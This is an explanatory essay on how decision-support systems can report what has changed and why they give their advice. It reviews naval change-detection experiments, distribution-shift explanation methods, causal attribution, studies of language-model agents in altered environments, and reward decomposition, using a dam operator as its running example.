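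Aircraft could also change after a participant had classified them. Eight times in each four-minute scenario, an aircraft turned hostile and headed for the ship. Participants did not have to report these changes. A change counted as noticed if the participant took some action on that aircraft within 15 seconds.

The 25 students with the table missed 14.9% of these critical changes (about 19 out of 128), and the 26 without it missed 13.2% (about 17). A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the two groups were equally fast. But the students with the table rated their mental load higher (7.2 out of 10, against 6.3) and let significantly more aircraft hit the ship.

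Eye tracking showed that participants spent only 2.4% of the time looking at the table, about six seconds per scenario. Both groups looked at nearly 90% of the critical changes in time, but participants with the table more often looked at a change and still failed to act on it.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the other tasks, so another 39 students only had to press a button whenever an aircraft turned hostile. This time, the group with the table missed far fewer changes, with a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. It was also faster, by about 0.7 standard deviations, and rated both mental load (6.0 against 7.2) and time pressure (5.1 against 6.2) lower.

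People also used the table more. Vallières and colleagues found that participants made 46% of their aircraft selections through it, compared with 12.5% in the first experiment. The standard deviation was also about 46 percentage points, which is possible only if some people worked almost entirely from the table while others hardly used it. Many participants preferred to watch the radar even when they had nothing else to do.

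### Was it workload, clutter or silence?

Vallières and colleagues conclude that the table overloaded people who were already close to their limit. This fits their finding that the table raised mental load in the busy task and lowered it in the simple one. But their table also differed from the 2005 table in ways that could matter just as much.

| | 2005 experiment | 2016, first experiment | 2016, second experiment |
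|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft on screen | About 50 | Up to 10 | Up to 10 |
| Other tasks | None | Classifying aircraft, judging urgency, firing missiles | None |
| Changes in the table | Significant ones only | All | All |
| Sound with a new row | Yes | No | No |
| Who works out whether an aircraft is hostile | Not part of the task | The participant | The computer |
| Effect on missed changes | None missed | No significant difference | Far fewer missed |

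The 2016 table logged all 33 changes in a scenario and gave each altered property its own row. Only 8 of the changes were critical, and the table did not mark them. A participant who consulted it therefore found mostly irrelevant entries, and then had to count threatening properties to learn whether an aircraft had turned hostile. She also had no cue for when a new row was worth reading. Ignoring such a table may have been sensible. Vallières and colleagues acknowledge the clutter and suggest putting the most important changes at the top, but they treat the clutter mainly as one more source of workload.

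Their second experiment shows that a long, silent table can help a person who has time to read it. But it doesn't show that workload alone caused the failure in the first experiment, because the researchers did more than remove the other tasks. They also had the computer work out each aircraft's threat level, and they turned a row grey once the participant had reported the change. Both made the table easier to use. To separate the effect of workload from that of the table's length and silence, someone would have to give people in the busy task a short table that listed only critical changes and announced them.

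An earlier paper from the same laboratory came close to running half of that test. *Supporting change detection in complex dynamic situations* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2012) reports that the table remained ineffective in the busy task even after the amount of information in it was reduced. This is evidence against length as the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence against poor selection, because a shorter list can still mix critical changes with trivial ones.

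*Pip and Pop*, by Chamberland, Hodgetts and colleagues, tested the sound without the table. It used the same ship-defence game, again with eight critical and 25 non-critical changes per scenario. In half of the scenarios, a short series of tones played at each critical change and at no other time. The tones didn't indicate which aircraft had changed, or how, but the 32 participants noticed 88% of the critical changes with them and 81% without them. With the tones, participants also responded about half a second sooner, rated the task as less demanding and left fewer aircraft unclassified.

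This result suggests that busy people can use help with noticing change if the help picks out the changes that matter and takes almost no effort to absorb. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two advantages, because the tones provided both. The tones were also never wrong and did not compete with other sounds, conditions that do not hold in a control room.

*The Benefits and the Costs of Using Auditory Warning Messages* (Chamberland, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2017) tested audio messages in a radar task. The 22 participants still missed about 22% of the critical changes, much as people had with visual cues in earlier work. The messages also led participants to judge objects as more threatening than they were. An advisor that announces every forecast change in an alarming tone could push the dam operator towards releasing water unnecessarily.

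In the first experiment of the 2016 study, a participant who happened to check a changed aircraft within 15 seconds got credit for noticing the change. The researchers concede in a footnote that this may have hidden some misses, since the group without a table missed far more in the second experiment, where the job was easier. The scoring may therefore also have hidden some benefit of the table, but it cannot explain the extra hits on the ship. The layout may have caused those, because making room for the table brought the aircraft on the radar slightly closer together. Vallières and colleagues consider this effect negligible, but a control group with an empty panel in the same place would have shown whether it was.

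### Does a change log help after an interruption?

The dam operator's main difficulty is returning after three hours away, not watching continuously. *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015) tested how well 62 students recovered from interruptions in the same game. One group had a change table, another had a timeline of when each aircraft would reach the ship, and the third had neither. In half the scenarios, the game disappeared for 24 seconds while participants answered three questions about the mission.

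After the interruption, the group without an aid took 2.15 seconds to make its first move, the group with the change table 2.57, and the group with the timeline 2.95. Forty seconds later, the unaided group was working at its old pace, while the other two still seemed a little slow. People with the table reported more mental load and more time pressure than the unaided group, although they spent only 5% of those 40 seconds looking at it. Hodgetts and colleagues suspect that an extra panel on the screen forces people to keep deciding whether to look at it. They recommend a filter that moves the most important changes to the top.

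This experiment gave the table little chance to be useful. To make the comparison fair, the researchers ensured that no aircraft turned hostile during the interruption or in the 20 seconds before and after it, so participants had no critical change to catch up on. The experiment is decent evidence of how much a change table burdens a busy person, but poor evidence of how much it helps after something important has happened.

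Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014) found the opposite in a study of drone missions, *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*. They gave the supervisors of a simulated team an interactive timeline of past events on a side screen. People with the aid recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately, according to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*. A supervisor's job is largely to know what the team has been doing, so the timeline directly helps with the main task, whereas the change table in the ship-defence game was relevant to only one of several tasks.

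The interruptions in these experiments lasted two minutes at most where their length is known, and the participants in the main experiments were students or members of the public. An experienced operator would know better which changes to look for. But the operator at the dam has been away for three hours, and she remembers 06:00 much less well than a participant remembers half a minute ago. She should therefore need a change report more than the participants did, though we can't estimate from these results how much it would help her.

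### Summaries of change in hospital handover

Hospitals face the same problem as the dam operator at every change of shift, when one nurse or doctor takes over patients from another. They have begun using large language models, AI that generates text, to help with the paperwork. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the development and introduction of such a system in several hospitals in Taiwan. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* (2026), by another team, compares how well different models extract structured information from invented handover conversations.

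Both lines of work are useful, but neither faster paperwork nor accurate extraction shows that a nurse will notice when a patient has got worse. An accurate summary can still leave the one new symptom until the fourth paragraph. A direct test would give some staff an AI-written account of what had changed since their last shift, give others the ordinary notes, and compare what each group noticed and did. The naval studies are a reason to run this experiment rather than assume its result.

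*Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, cites a study in which AI assistance improved some radiologists' performance, worsened others' and left the rest unchanged. Neither experience nor earlier use of AI tools reliably predicted who would benefit. The reviewers ask whether hospitals should sort out how handover works before they add AI to it.

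Better selection does not require a language model. *A Surgical Handover System for Patient Physiology and Safety* (2025) compared surgical handovers before and after a new system was introduced. Staff pointed out the sickest patients at the start of 4% of handovers before the change and 99% after it. The share of handovers with a priority list rose from 28% to 80%. The median meeting lasted 11 minutes before and 8 after, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures describe only what people said in the meetings, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the system's effect from that of other improvements made at the same time. A list of the sickest patients can also miss changes, such as a patient who was well yesterday and is slightly unwell today. Still, the study makes it plausible that a team can put the important items first without spending more time.

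### What does a change report need?

First, a list of changes needs to be selective. A log of everything that has happened leaves readers to find the important changes themselves, which the 2016 participants mostly declined to do. Deciding which changes to report is a separate problem from detecting them with an algorithm. St. John and Smallman think simple "trip wires" are often enough, such as an alert when an aircraft drops below a set altitude. An AI advisor can also give priority to the changes that altered its advice, which the naval displays could not do.

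Any filter will sometimes leave out something important, and a reader who relies on it may stop looking for herself. She would then be relying too much on the change report, rather than on the advice. The 2005 experiment could not reveal this danger because its table was complete. A sensible precaution is to keep the full log one click away and state what the filter leaves out. At the dam, for example, the report could note that it omits level changes under two centimetres.

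Second, the advisor must identify the change in terms the decision-maker can use. The red triangles of 2005 did not do this, because they marked an aircraft but left participants to guess its behaviour. The 2016 table was more specific, but it listed altered properties, and the participant needed to know that the aircraft had turned hostile. "Inflow forecast for noon revised from 200 to 340 cubic metres per second" is better than "forecast updated", and it would be better still with a note that the reservoir would now fill before the storm has passed.

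The third is a place in the main task, and researchers disagree about this one. St. John and Smallman would normally keep changes in an unobtrusive table at the edge of the screen and mark them on the map only when the user selects a row. But in a mission supervision task, they found that people did better when new messages appeared on the map immediately. They suggest that the extra clutter may be worth it just after an interruption, because catching up is then the main task. Hodgetts and colleagues instead propose hiding their change table just after an interruption, when workload is highest, and bringing it back gradually.

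Both proposals make sense for the tasks studied. A participant in the ship-defence game returned to aircraft that needed a decision within seconds, and reading anything used up that time. The dam operator at 09:00 has one decision to make and hours before the flood arrives, so the change report belongs next to the new advice, where she will see it before she opens a gate. If she returns to find water already near the top of the dam, she needs the advice and the one change behind it, and can read the rest of the list after the gates are open.

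## How can a system detect a change and describe it?

In the naval experiments, the simulator recorded exactly what each aircraft had done, so the change table was easy to fill in. A real advisor has to work out from data alone whether something changed, what changed and what caused it, and software can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the next. An alarm at the dam may go off because this week's river readings differ from last week's, but not show that one tributary accounts for nearly all of the difference. A system that identifies the tributary may still be unable to tell whether the cause is rain, melting snow or a broken gauge.

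A system can adapt to a change without explicitly detecting or characterising it, as Balloch (2024) points out in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a thesis on systems that learn by trial and error. That is fine for a robot working alone, but a flood advisor that adapted this way would have nothing to put in a change report, even if its advice improved.

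### Detection and false alarms

A two-sample test compares a batch of old data with a batch of new data. Suppose the river above the dam carried an average of 10 cubic metres per second more this April than last. Flow varies from day to day, so two Aprils would differ a little even if nothing about the river had changed. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as this one. If that frequency, called the p-value, is below a threshold, traditionally 5%, the software raises an alarm.

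The threshold is also the false-alarm rate, so a test with a 5% threshold raises an alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. A system that tests 20 gauges every hour runs 480 tests a day and would raise about 24 false alarms. Dividing the threshold by 480 keeps the chance of any false alarm in a day to 5% at most, but a real change then has to be larger or last longer before the test detects it. Standard tests also assume independent readings, but a river's reading at 09:00 resembles the one at 08:00, so the true false-alarm rate can be well above 5%.

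Testing each gauge separately also misses changes in how the gauges move together. An alternative is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (Kulinski and Inouye, 2023) includes this method in its survey of detection methods. If the classifier beats guessing on examples it wasn't trained on, something has changed.

Either kind of alarm shows the operator that two batches of data differ, but not which quantity changed, in which direction or by how much, so neither is a change report. She also doesn't learn whether the difference matters, because with enough readings a test will detect even a rise of one millimetre.

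### A readable map from old data to new

Kulinski and Inouye criticize most research for stopping at detection and assuming a human operator can work out the rest. They instead describe a change as instructions for turning the old data into the new, such as "Add 140 to every inflow forecast." Mathematically, the instructions are a transport map, a function T that moves each old data point x to a new position T(x).

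There are usually infinitely many maps that fit. If the old and new data form identical round clouds in different places, for instance, one can slide the first cloud onto the second and then rotate it by any angle, and the two will still match. Kulinski and Inouye prefer the map that moves the points as little as possible, which they defend as an assumption of simplicity. But even that map may move every point differently, so nobody could read it. They therefore search only within a set of simple maps, Ω, and accept an imperfect match. The method chooses the T in Ω that minimises

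E[c(x, T(x))] + λ · φ(T(old), new)

The first term is the average of c, the squared distance each point travels. In the second term, φ measures how far the moved data still are from the new data, and λ sets how heavily that mismatch counts. For φ, the paper uses the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest average squared distance points must travel to turn one dataset into the other. To save computing time, the software computes the unrestricted map once and then looks for the readable map closest to it.

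They propose two families of readable maps. A k-sparse map changes at most k features, such as k of the gauges. The software picks the k features whose averages differ most between the old and new data. A k-cluster map sorts the data into k groups and moves each group by its own fixed amount. The software pairs old points with new ones before clustering the pairs, because groups found separately in the old and new data might not match.

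A score called PercentExplained gives the share of the original squared distance that the map removes. Suppose every reading has risen by 6 centimetres at the north gauge, by 2 at the south gauge, and not at all at the town gauge. The squared distance is 36 + 4 = 40. A map that shifts only the north gauge's readings removes 36 of this, or 90%, and a map that shifts the readings at both gauges removes all of it. The operator could start with the simpler map and ask for more detail.

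The result depends on the units. If the south gauge recorded millimetres, its rise would count as 20 instead of 2, and the one-gauge map would report the south gauge. Kulinski and Inouye warn that scaling can make their maps misleading, so a designer has to decide which changes in level, flow and rainfall count as equally large before the maps are useful.

The k-cluster version suits forecasts. Weather services run a forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions, which gives a spread of possible outcomes. Suppose four runs predict these inflows for noon, in cubic metres per second:

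| Forecast made at | Mild run A | Mild run B | Severe run A | Severe run B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 100 | 120 | 280 | 300 | 200 |
| 09:00 | 100 | 120 | 560 | 580 | 340 |

The average of the four runs has risen by 140, but two runs are unchanged and the other two have risen by 280, so the mean squared distance is 39,200. A map that adds 140 to all four runs leaves each one 140 away from its match. This reduces the mean squared distance to 19,600, so the map explains only 50% of the change. A map with two clusters adds nothing to the mild runs and 280 to the severe ones, and explains 100%. It is also much more useful to the operator, because it shows that the mild outcome is unchanged and the severe one is far worse.

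### How well do the maps work on real data?

Kulinski and Inouye's main example comes from the 1994 US census. They treated men as the old data and women as the new, so the "change" was a difference between two groups rather than a change over time. When they compared averages, they found that women had a 20% lower chance of earning over $50,000. Using a map with four clusters, they found the largest gap among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the chance fell from nearly 100% to 38%. This detail is useful, but the clusters were defined partly by income. The men in that cluster were there partly because they earned a lot, so the figures don't describe all middle-aged male graduates.

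The maps worked less well on online comments, where each of about 30,000 words is a feature. The best three instructions for turning comments about women into comments about men were to add "man", add "men" and remove "woman". Together they explained 10.8% of the difference. A list of ten words, still short enough to read, explained only 16.8%.

In a comparison of benign and malignant tumour samples, simple shifts in four of nine measurements explained about half of the difference, and shifts in all nine explained nearly 80%. A more flexible map explained 100%, but it changed different samples in different ways. PercentExplained lets a user balance simplicity against completeness, but it measures only how much of the difference a map leaves out, not which part. At the dam, a map that explained 85% of the change in spring flows might omit the few extreme days that cause floods.

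For images, the method shows pairs of pictures instead of instructions. Kulinski and Inouye trained an image generator to convert tissue slides from one hospital to the style of another, and the pairs clearly showed that each hospital stained its slides differently. The same generator could change the hair colour in photographs of celebrities but could not make anyone bald, because such generators tend to preserve the content of a picture. A viewer would see convincing pictures that left out the real change, with no low score to warn them.

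None of these experiments tested whether the explanations helped people. Kulinski and Inouye reasonably treat a smaller k as more readable, and leave the operator to judge whether a particular explanation makes sense.

### Subgroups

A map can fit the data as a whole and still misdescribe part of it. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (Stein, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used low-income people in the census data as the old data and high-income people as the new. A k-cluster map removed 87% of the distance between the two overall, but only 73.6% among women. The map moved a mostly male cluster onto a mostly female one, which implied that changing sex was part of reaching a high income.

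Similarly, if a warm spring makes the dam's mountain gauges read as the valley gauges used to, a map might describe the change partly by turning mountain gauges into valley gauges. The numbers would match well even though no gauge has moved.

Stein and colleagues repair this by calculating PercentExplained separately for each group and choosing the map with the highest score for its worst-explained group. In the census example, this raised the figure for women to 81.8% and lowered the overall figure only slightly, from 87% to 86.6%. They then ran larger tests and also measured feasibility, the share of data points for which the instructed change is possible. All results are percentages, given first without the repair and then with it.

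| Data | Explained overall | Explained in worst group | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 24.9 → 24.3 | 6.1 → 21.9 | 84.7 → 100 |
| Tumour samples | 85.4 → 84.5 | 53.3 → 73.2 | 58.5 → 58.5 |
| Online comments | 12.7 → 6.2 | 3.9 → 6.2 | 57.5 → 61.8 |
| Animal photographs | 4.5 → 12.3 | −16.6 → −4.7 | 21.0 → 48.6 |

The repair clearly works on the first two datasets. On the comments, it halved the overall figure, which Stein and colleagues describe as a slight loss, and it improved the worst group's figure by less than the variation between runs. On the photographs, the worst group's figure stayed negative, so this group ended up further from the new data with the map than it would have been without one.

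They also checked whether a small disturbance of the old data, such as changing 1% of the values in a feature, greatly changed the explanation. On average the repair made explanations more stable on all four datasets, but the worst cases became slightly less stable on the tumour and comment datasets. Stability matters in a change report because an operator who gets a different account after a trivial correction to the data will reasonably stop reading the report.

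The main tests also required someone to name the groups in advance, so this repair does not help a design team that never thinks to separate mountain gauges from valley gauges.

### Descriptions in words

Most operators would prefer a sentence to a map. *GSCLIP* (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022) presents an early system that describes the difference between two sets of images in English. The system first generates many candidate sentences, some by filling templates with labels and some with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. To test a candidate such as "a photo of a cat with grass", it also forms the opposite, "a photo of a cat without grass". A second model, CLIP, converts images and sentences into positions in a common space, so the system can measure where each image lies along the line between the two sentences. It then compares the two sets on this measure with a two-sample test and ranks the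 candidates by p-value.

With template sentences only, the top-ranked sentence was correct for 30% of the pairs of image sets in one collection, and a correct sentence was among the top five for 63%. This is much better than chance, since each object had 66 candidates on average. But a sentence counted as correct if it contained the label of either set, so "indoor" would pass whether the cats had moved indoors or outdoors. The scores therefore don't measure whether the system got the direction of a change right, which matters because a report with the wrong direction is worse than no report.

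Zhu and colleagues also used the 5% threshold, and with GPT-2 they tested up to 3,700 generated candidate sentences for each object. If two sets of images did not differ, about 185 of 3,700 candidates would pass by chance. Ranking puts the strongest candidates first, but one will always rank first, even if nothing has changed.

Current language models write far better candidates than GPT-2, and can write them directly from a table of readings or a maintenance log. They can also put a calculated map into words: "The mild forecasts for noon are unchanged since 06:00, but the severe ones have risen by 280 cubic metres per second." This second use is safer because software can check the sentence against the calculated figures. If a model proposes a change from the raw data itself, fluent wording is no evidence that the change happened. The proposal must still be tested against all the data, and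 that test is the part of GSCLIP most worth keeping.

Stein and colleagues combined the two approaches for their photographs. A model wrote a caption for each picture, and the software then calculated a map over the words in the captions. For a cluster of antelopes, the unrepaired map removed "horns" and added "spiky", which turned them into porcupines. The repaired map turned them into horses, which have hooves, as antelopes do. The map cannot account for any detail that the captions omit.

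### What caused the change?

Readers can easily mistake a description of a change for an explanation of its cause, as Kulinski and Inouye warn about their own maps. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) address causes directly in *Why did the distribution change?* Their method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each variable has a mechanism, which gives the probability of each value the variable can take, given the values of its direct causes. In a simple graph for the dam, with one arrow from rain to inflow, the two mechanisms are the pattern of rainfall and the way the ground turns rain into inflow.

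The probabilities for the whole system are the product of its mechanisms, so software can replace one old mechanism with its new version, keep the others, and calculate how the inflow would have changed.

Suppose that last April brought 10 millimetres of rain a day on average, and each millimetre produced 5 cubic metres per second of inflow, for an average inflow of 50. Then a forest fire left the ground less able to absorb water. This April brought 12 millimetres a day, and each produced 8 cubic metres per second, so the average inflow was 96. How much of the rise of 46 is due to the rain depends on which mechanism the software replaces first:

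| Order of replacement | Due to rain | Due to ground |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, then ground (50 → 60 → 96) | 10 | 36 |
| Ground, then rain (50 → 80 → 96) | 16 | 30 |
| Average | 13 | 33 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) says the reason for averaging is that the results depend on the order. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), which uses the same technique to explain changes in a model's performance, proves that an unchanged mechanism gets a share of zero and that the shares add up to the total. These properties are useful in a change report because the operator gets a complete account that attributes nothing to unchanged mechanisms.

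But the properties hold relative to the graph, which the method assumes is known, as Kulinski and Inouye note. Suppose there was no fire and the ground still yields 5 cubic metres per second for each millimetre of rain. The extra water came from snow, which added 36 cubic metres per second this April and nothing last April. The inflow is again 60 + 36 = 96. If the graph leaves out snow, the software finds that the same rain now comes with more inflow. It gives rain a share of 10 and attributes the remaining 36 to the ground. The shares add up correctly, and the operator sends a crew to inspect a hillside that has not changed.

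An arrow that points the wrong way causes a different error. If only the rainfall has changed but the graph shows inflow causing rainfall, both mechanisms in the graph will usually appear to have changed, so the report would list two changes instead of one.

An algorithm that learns the graph from data might draw that arrow, although no engineer would. With only two variables, the data often fit either direction equally well. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) applies Budhathoki and colleagues' method to such a learned graph. The method's original simulations examined how accuracy depends on the number of samples and the size of the change. More samples reduce errors in estimating a mechanism, but they don't add a missing variable, such as snow, to the graph. A follow-up, *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024), addresses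 when the shares can be interpreted as causal.

Engineers know much of the causal graph for a reservoir from physics, but the causes of a hospital patient's decline are often disputed. A precise estimate of how much each cause contributed would therefore deserve much less trust in the hospital.

### Do AI agents notice changed surroundings?

So far, a person has chosen the data to compare. An advisor built on a language-model agent might have to notice a change for itself. Such an agent is a program in which the model issues commands, reads the results and chooses the next command. In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (September 2026), Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues tested how well such agents cope.

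Researchers started with computer tasks that an agent had already solved and looked for an assumption that each solution depended on, such as being able to write to a certain folder. They then changed the environment to make the assumption false, for example by making the folder read-only, but left the instructions unchanged. They kept an altered task only if the original solution now failed, a revised solution worked, and GPT-5.5 could solve the task at least once. This gave 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three collections, which they used to test seven models.

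Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first collection, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third. Some drop was inevitable, because Singh and colleagues kept only changes that made a working solution fail. The figures therefore don't show how often ordinary changes cause agents to fail.

On the first collection, GPT-5.4-mini solved slightly more of the original tasks than Kimi-2.6 (94.5% against 92.7%) but far fewer of the altered ones (61.9% against 74.7%), so a company that tested an advisor only under normal conditions could easily pick the wrong model.

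Models sometimes missed the change, and sometimes noticed it but failed to diagnose it or revise their approach. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was different in about 80% of attempts at the altered tasks. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the change in 78.5% of attempts and revised its approach in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Weaker models more often repeated a command that had already failed. GPT-5.5 also judged which of these stages each attempt reached and may have favoured its own transcripts, but its success rate was also higher than Grok-4.20's (74.5% against 35.5%).

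When Singh and colleagues disclosed the exact change in the instructions, without advice on how to handle it, the agents recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. A change report evidently helps agents too, at least when it is correct and they have only one change to handle.

Training on altered tasks can also help. Ordinary training on computer tasks raised a small model's success on unaltered tasks from 36.3% to 56.9%, but on altered tasks only from 7.1% to 11.1%. When half of the training tasks were altered versions of the other half, success on new altered tasks reached 29.5%. It rose to 37.9% when the model was also trained to label each step, for example as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. Such labels might give designers a record of when an advisor first detected a possible change.

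Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, also found that agents often don't act on what they see. They put the complete solution to each task in the agent's environment, for instance in a file called "solution" or behind a documented command. In one collection of everyday digital tasks, agents saw the documentation in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. In a collection of terminal tasks, agents came across the file in about 80% of attempts and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

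Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack curiosity about unexpected information. Their experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, that an agent might leave a file called "solution" alone because using it looks like cheating. One model's results support their conclusion, since it used the file in 11% of attempts when set to reason briefly and in 37% when set to reason at length. Singh and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because no one could mistake a read-only folder for a forbidden shortcut.

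The position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) attributes the problem to the agents varying their actions at random instead of maintaining a model of their surroundings and updating it from what they encounter. If that is right, asking such an agent what has changed is a poor way to find out, because it has no earlier picture to compare with. An advisor should instead store its earlier data and let a separate program compare it with the new data.

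### Sudden and gradual change

Singh and colleagues' agents met one change, which was already in place when they started. They had never worked in the original environment, so they had to notice that the changed one didn't behave as computers usually do. The dam operator's situation is different because the world changes, possibly slowly, while the advisor is running.

Balloch reserves "novelty" for a change that is sudden, impossible to anticipate and previously unseen. Such a change has a stable situation before it and another after it, which makes it much easier to study than change in general. A gradual change has no such boundary. If a gauge drifts by one millimetre a day, a test that compares today with yesterday will probably never raise an alarm, but after a year the reading is off by 36.5 centimetres. A comparison with a fixed date would catch the drift, so an advisor needs at least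 two comparisons, one with the operator's last visit and one with a much older baseline.

Some sudden changes are also hard to discover because nothing goes wrong. In one of Balloch's simulated worlds, lava that used to end the game becomes safe to walk on, which opens a shortcut. DreamerV2, a learning system, never found the shortcut because it had learned to avoid lava. WorldCloner, which represents the world as explicit rules, did find it. At the dam, an advisor that always respects the release limit protecting a building site will never collect data showing that the crew has left, so the operator has to tell it.

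Balloch also mentions "nuisance novelties", changes that make no difference to the best course of action. A detector will report these too. To separate them out, the system must check which changes alter its advice. A later section covers that calculation.

### Has the river changed, or the gauge?

At 09:00 the gauge above the reservoir shows an inflow of 340 cubic metres per second, up from 200 at 06:00. Either the inflow has risen by 140 or the gauge has started to read 140 too high. The recorded numbers are identical in both cases, so every method in this section would give the same result, whether an alarm from the two-sample test, a reported rise at that gauge from the transport map, or a sentence from a language model. Balloch counts sensors as part of the environment, so in his terms both are changes in the world. That may be good enough for a robot that only needs to keep working,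 but the operator would open the gates if the river had risen and call a technician if the gauge were faulty.

A causal graph can show the difference between a change in the river and a fault in the gauge, with an arrow from the true flow to the reading, but nobody observes the true flow. The software must infer both the flow and the gauge's error from one reading, and a longer record from the same gauge won't solve that problem. A sudden jump to exactly zero suggests a fault, and a smooth rise after rain suggests a flood. These judgements depend on how rivers and gauges usually behave, so they are least reliable in unusual weather.

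The system can check the inflow gauge against independent evidence, such as how much water the reservoir gains. If the gauge reads 340 cubic metres per second and the dam is releasing 100, the reservoir should gain 240 cubic metres every second, or 864,000 in an hour, once the water has had time to arrive. If it gains only 360,000 in that hour, the implied inflow is 200 cubic metres per second, so the gauge is probably wrong. However, the level sensor or the release meter could be at fault, and two instruments on the same power supply can fail together.

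Until that evidence arrives, the advisor can report that the gauge reading has risen by 140 since 06:00, but it should not report that the inflow has risen. It can add that the reservoir level does not yet confirm a rise in inflow, and that the next hour's level or a phone call to someone near the river would show which explanation is right.

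## How can a system show why it advises one action over another?

Suppose a dam operator confirms from the reservoir level that the river has risen. She then knows what has changed, but not why the system advises her to release water. To judge that advice, she needs to know which options the system compared, what outcome it expects from each, how it values those outcomes, and how much better the best option is than the next best.

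She could disagree with the system on any of these. It may have compared holding the water with making a large release, and ignored a small release. It may expect a lower flood peak than she does, or treat a flooded street as no worse than a water shortage in August. If the margin between the options is small, she might reasonably decide based on something that isn't in the data, such as a gate that has been sticking all week.

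A dam can release any amount of water, so the options to compare need some thought. Nunes and Jannach reviewed only systems that choose among a limited number of alternatives, and excluded those that calculate a single mathematically optimal answer. A designer at the dam would have to turn such a calculation into a few alternatives, such as holding the water, releasing 100 cubic metres per second, or releasing 200. The selection matters because poor advice can look good when the other options are worse.

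*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) offers a simple way to explain why a system chose one of two options, which is to identify what would have gone worse if it had chosen the other. For example, if a vehicle took road A and the other route would have taken longer, the explanation is that it took road A to save time.

### What a learned policy calculates

Many advisors learn what to recommend through reinforcement learning. The software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Many policies rely on Q-values. Q(s, a) estimates the total reward from taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on. Later rewards usually count a little less than earlier ones. The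 system recommends the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose that at 09:00 the dam's advisor gives releasing a Q-value of −82 and holding a Q-value of −98. Both are negative because the storm will do some damage either way. The operator can see that releasing scores 16 points higher, but she can't recover the expected outcomes, or their values, from the two numbers.

The best-known explanation methods measure how inputs affect an output, so they don't reveal why a system advises one action over another. LIME changes the inputs slightly many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP uses Shapley values to divide an output among the inputs. With either method, a designer could show that the storm forecast influences the score for releasing water more than any other input does.

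That wouldn't answer "why not hold?" Suppose the storm forecast lowers the scores for releasing and holding by 60 points each. It is then the most important input to both scores, yet has no effect on which is higher. A designer could avoid this problem by applying SHAP to the difference between the scores, which would give the forecast a share of zero. But the operator would still have only a list of inputs. If the reservoir level accounts for 12 points in favour of releasing, she doesn't learn whether those points stand for flooded streets or danger to the dam.

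In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to a learned controller for a simulated plant in which two pumps control the water levels in four connected tanks. They found that the voltage of pump 1 depended most on how far tank 2 was from its target level, and the voltage of pump 2 on how far tank 1 was from its target. This helps an engineer check the controller, but an operator who would have run pump 1 more slowly still doesn't know what would have gone wrong.

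### Splitting the score by goal

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the goals separate from the start. A reward is often a sum of parts, such as points for reaching a target minus points for using fuel. Instead of learning one Q-value for the sum, their system learns one for each goal, c, and adds them up to choose an action:

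Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

To compare two actions, the software subtracts the scores goal by goal. Suppose the dam's advisor has six goals:

| Goal | Release | Hold | Advantage of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid flooding in the town | −40 | −70 | +30 |
| Avoid damage to the dam | −5 | −25 | +20 |
| Generate electricity | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Keep water for the summer | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| Protect the building site | −12 | −2 | −10 |
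| Limit wear on the gates | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | −82 | −98 | +16 |

Six rows are manageable, but some systems have far more goals. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a "minimal sufficient explanation", which contains only the goals that decide the comparison. The software calculates it in two steps.

It starts with the disadvantages of releasing, which total 37 points (25 + 10 + 2). It then adds up the advantages, largest first, until they outweigh the disadvantages. The 30 points for the town are not enough, but the 20 points for the dam bring the sum to 50.

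Next, the software looks for the disadvantages that make both advantages necessary. The larger advantage alone is worth 30 points, so it finds the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than 30. The summer supply alone (25) is not enough, but adding the building site brings the total to 35.

The explanation leaves out electricity and gate wear because they don't affect the result. The other four goals fit into one sentence: "Releasing water reduces flooding in the town and the risk of damage to the dam, which outweighs the lost summer water and the harm to the building site."

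An explanation in this form is easy to correct. If the operator removes the building site, which the crew has left, the disadvantages fall to 27, so the benefit to the town outweighs them on its own, and the margin grows from 16 points to 26. (Strictly, the system should then recalculate everything, because its later decisions would no longer need to protect the site.)

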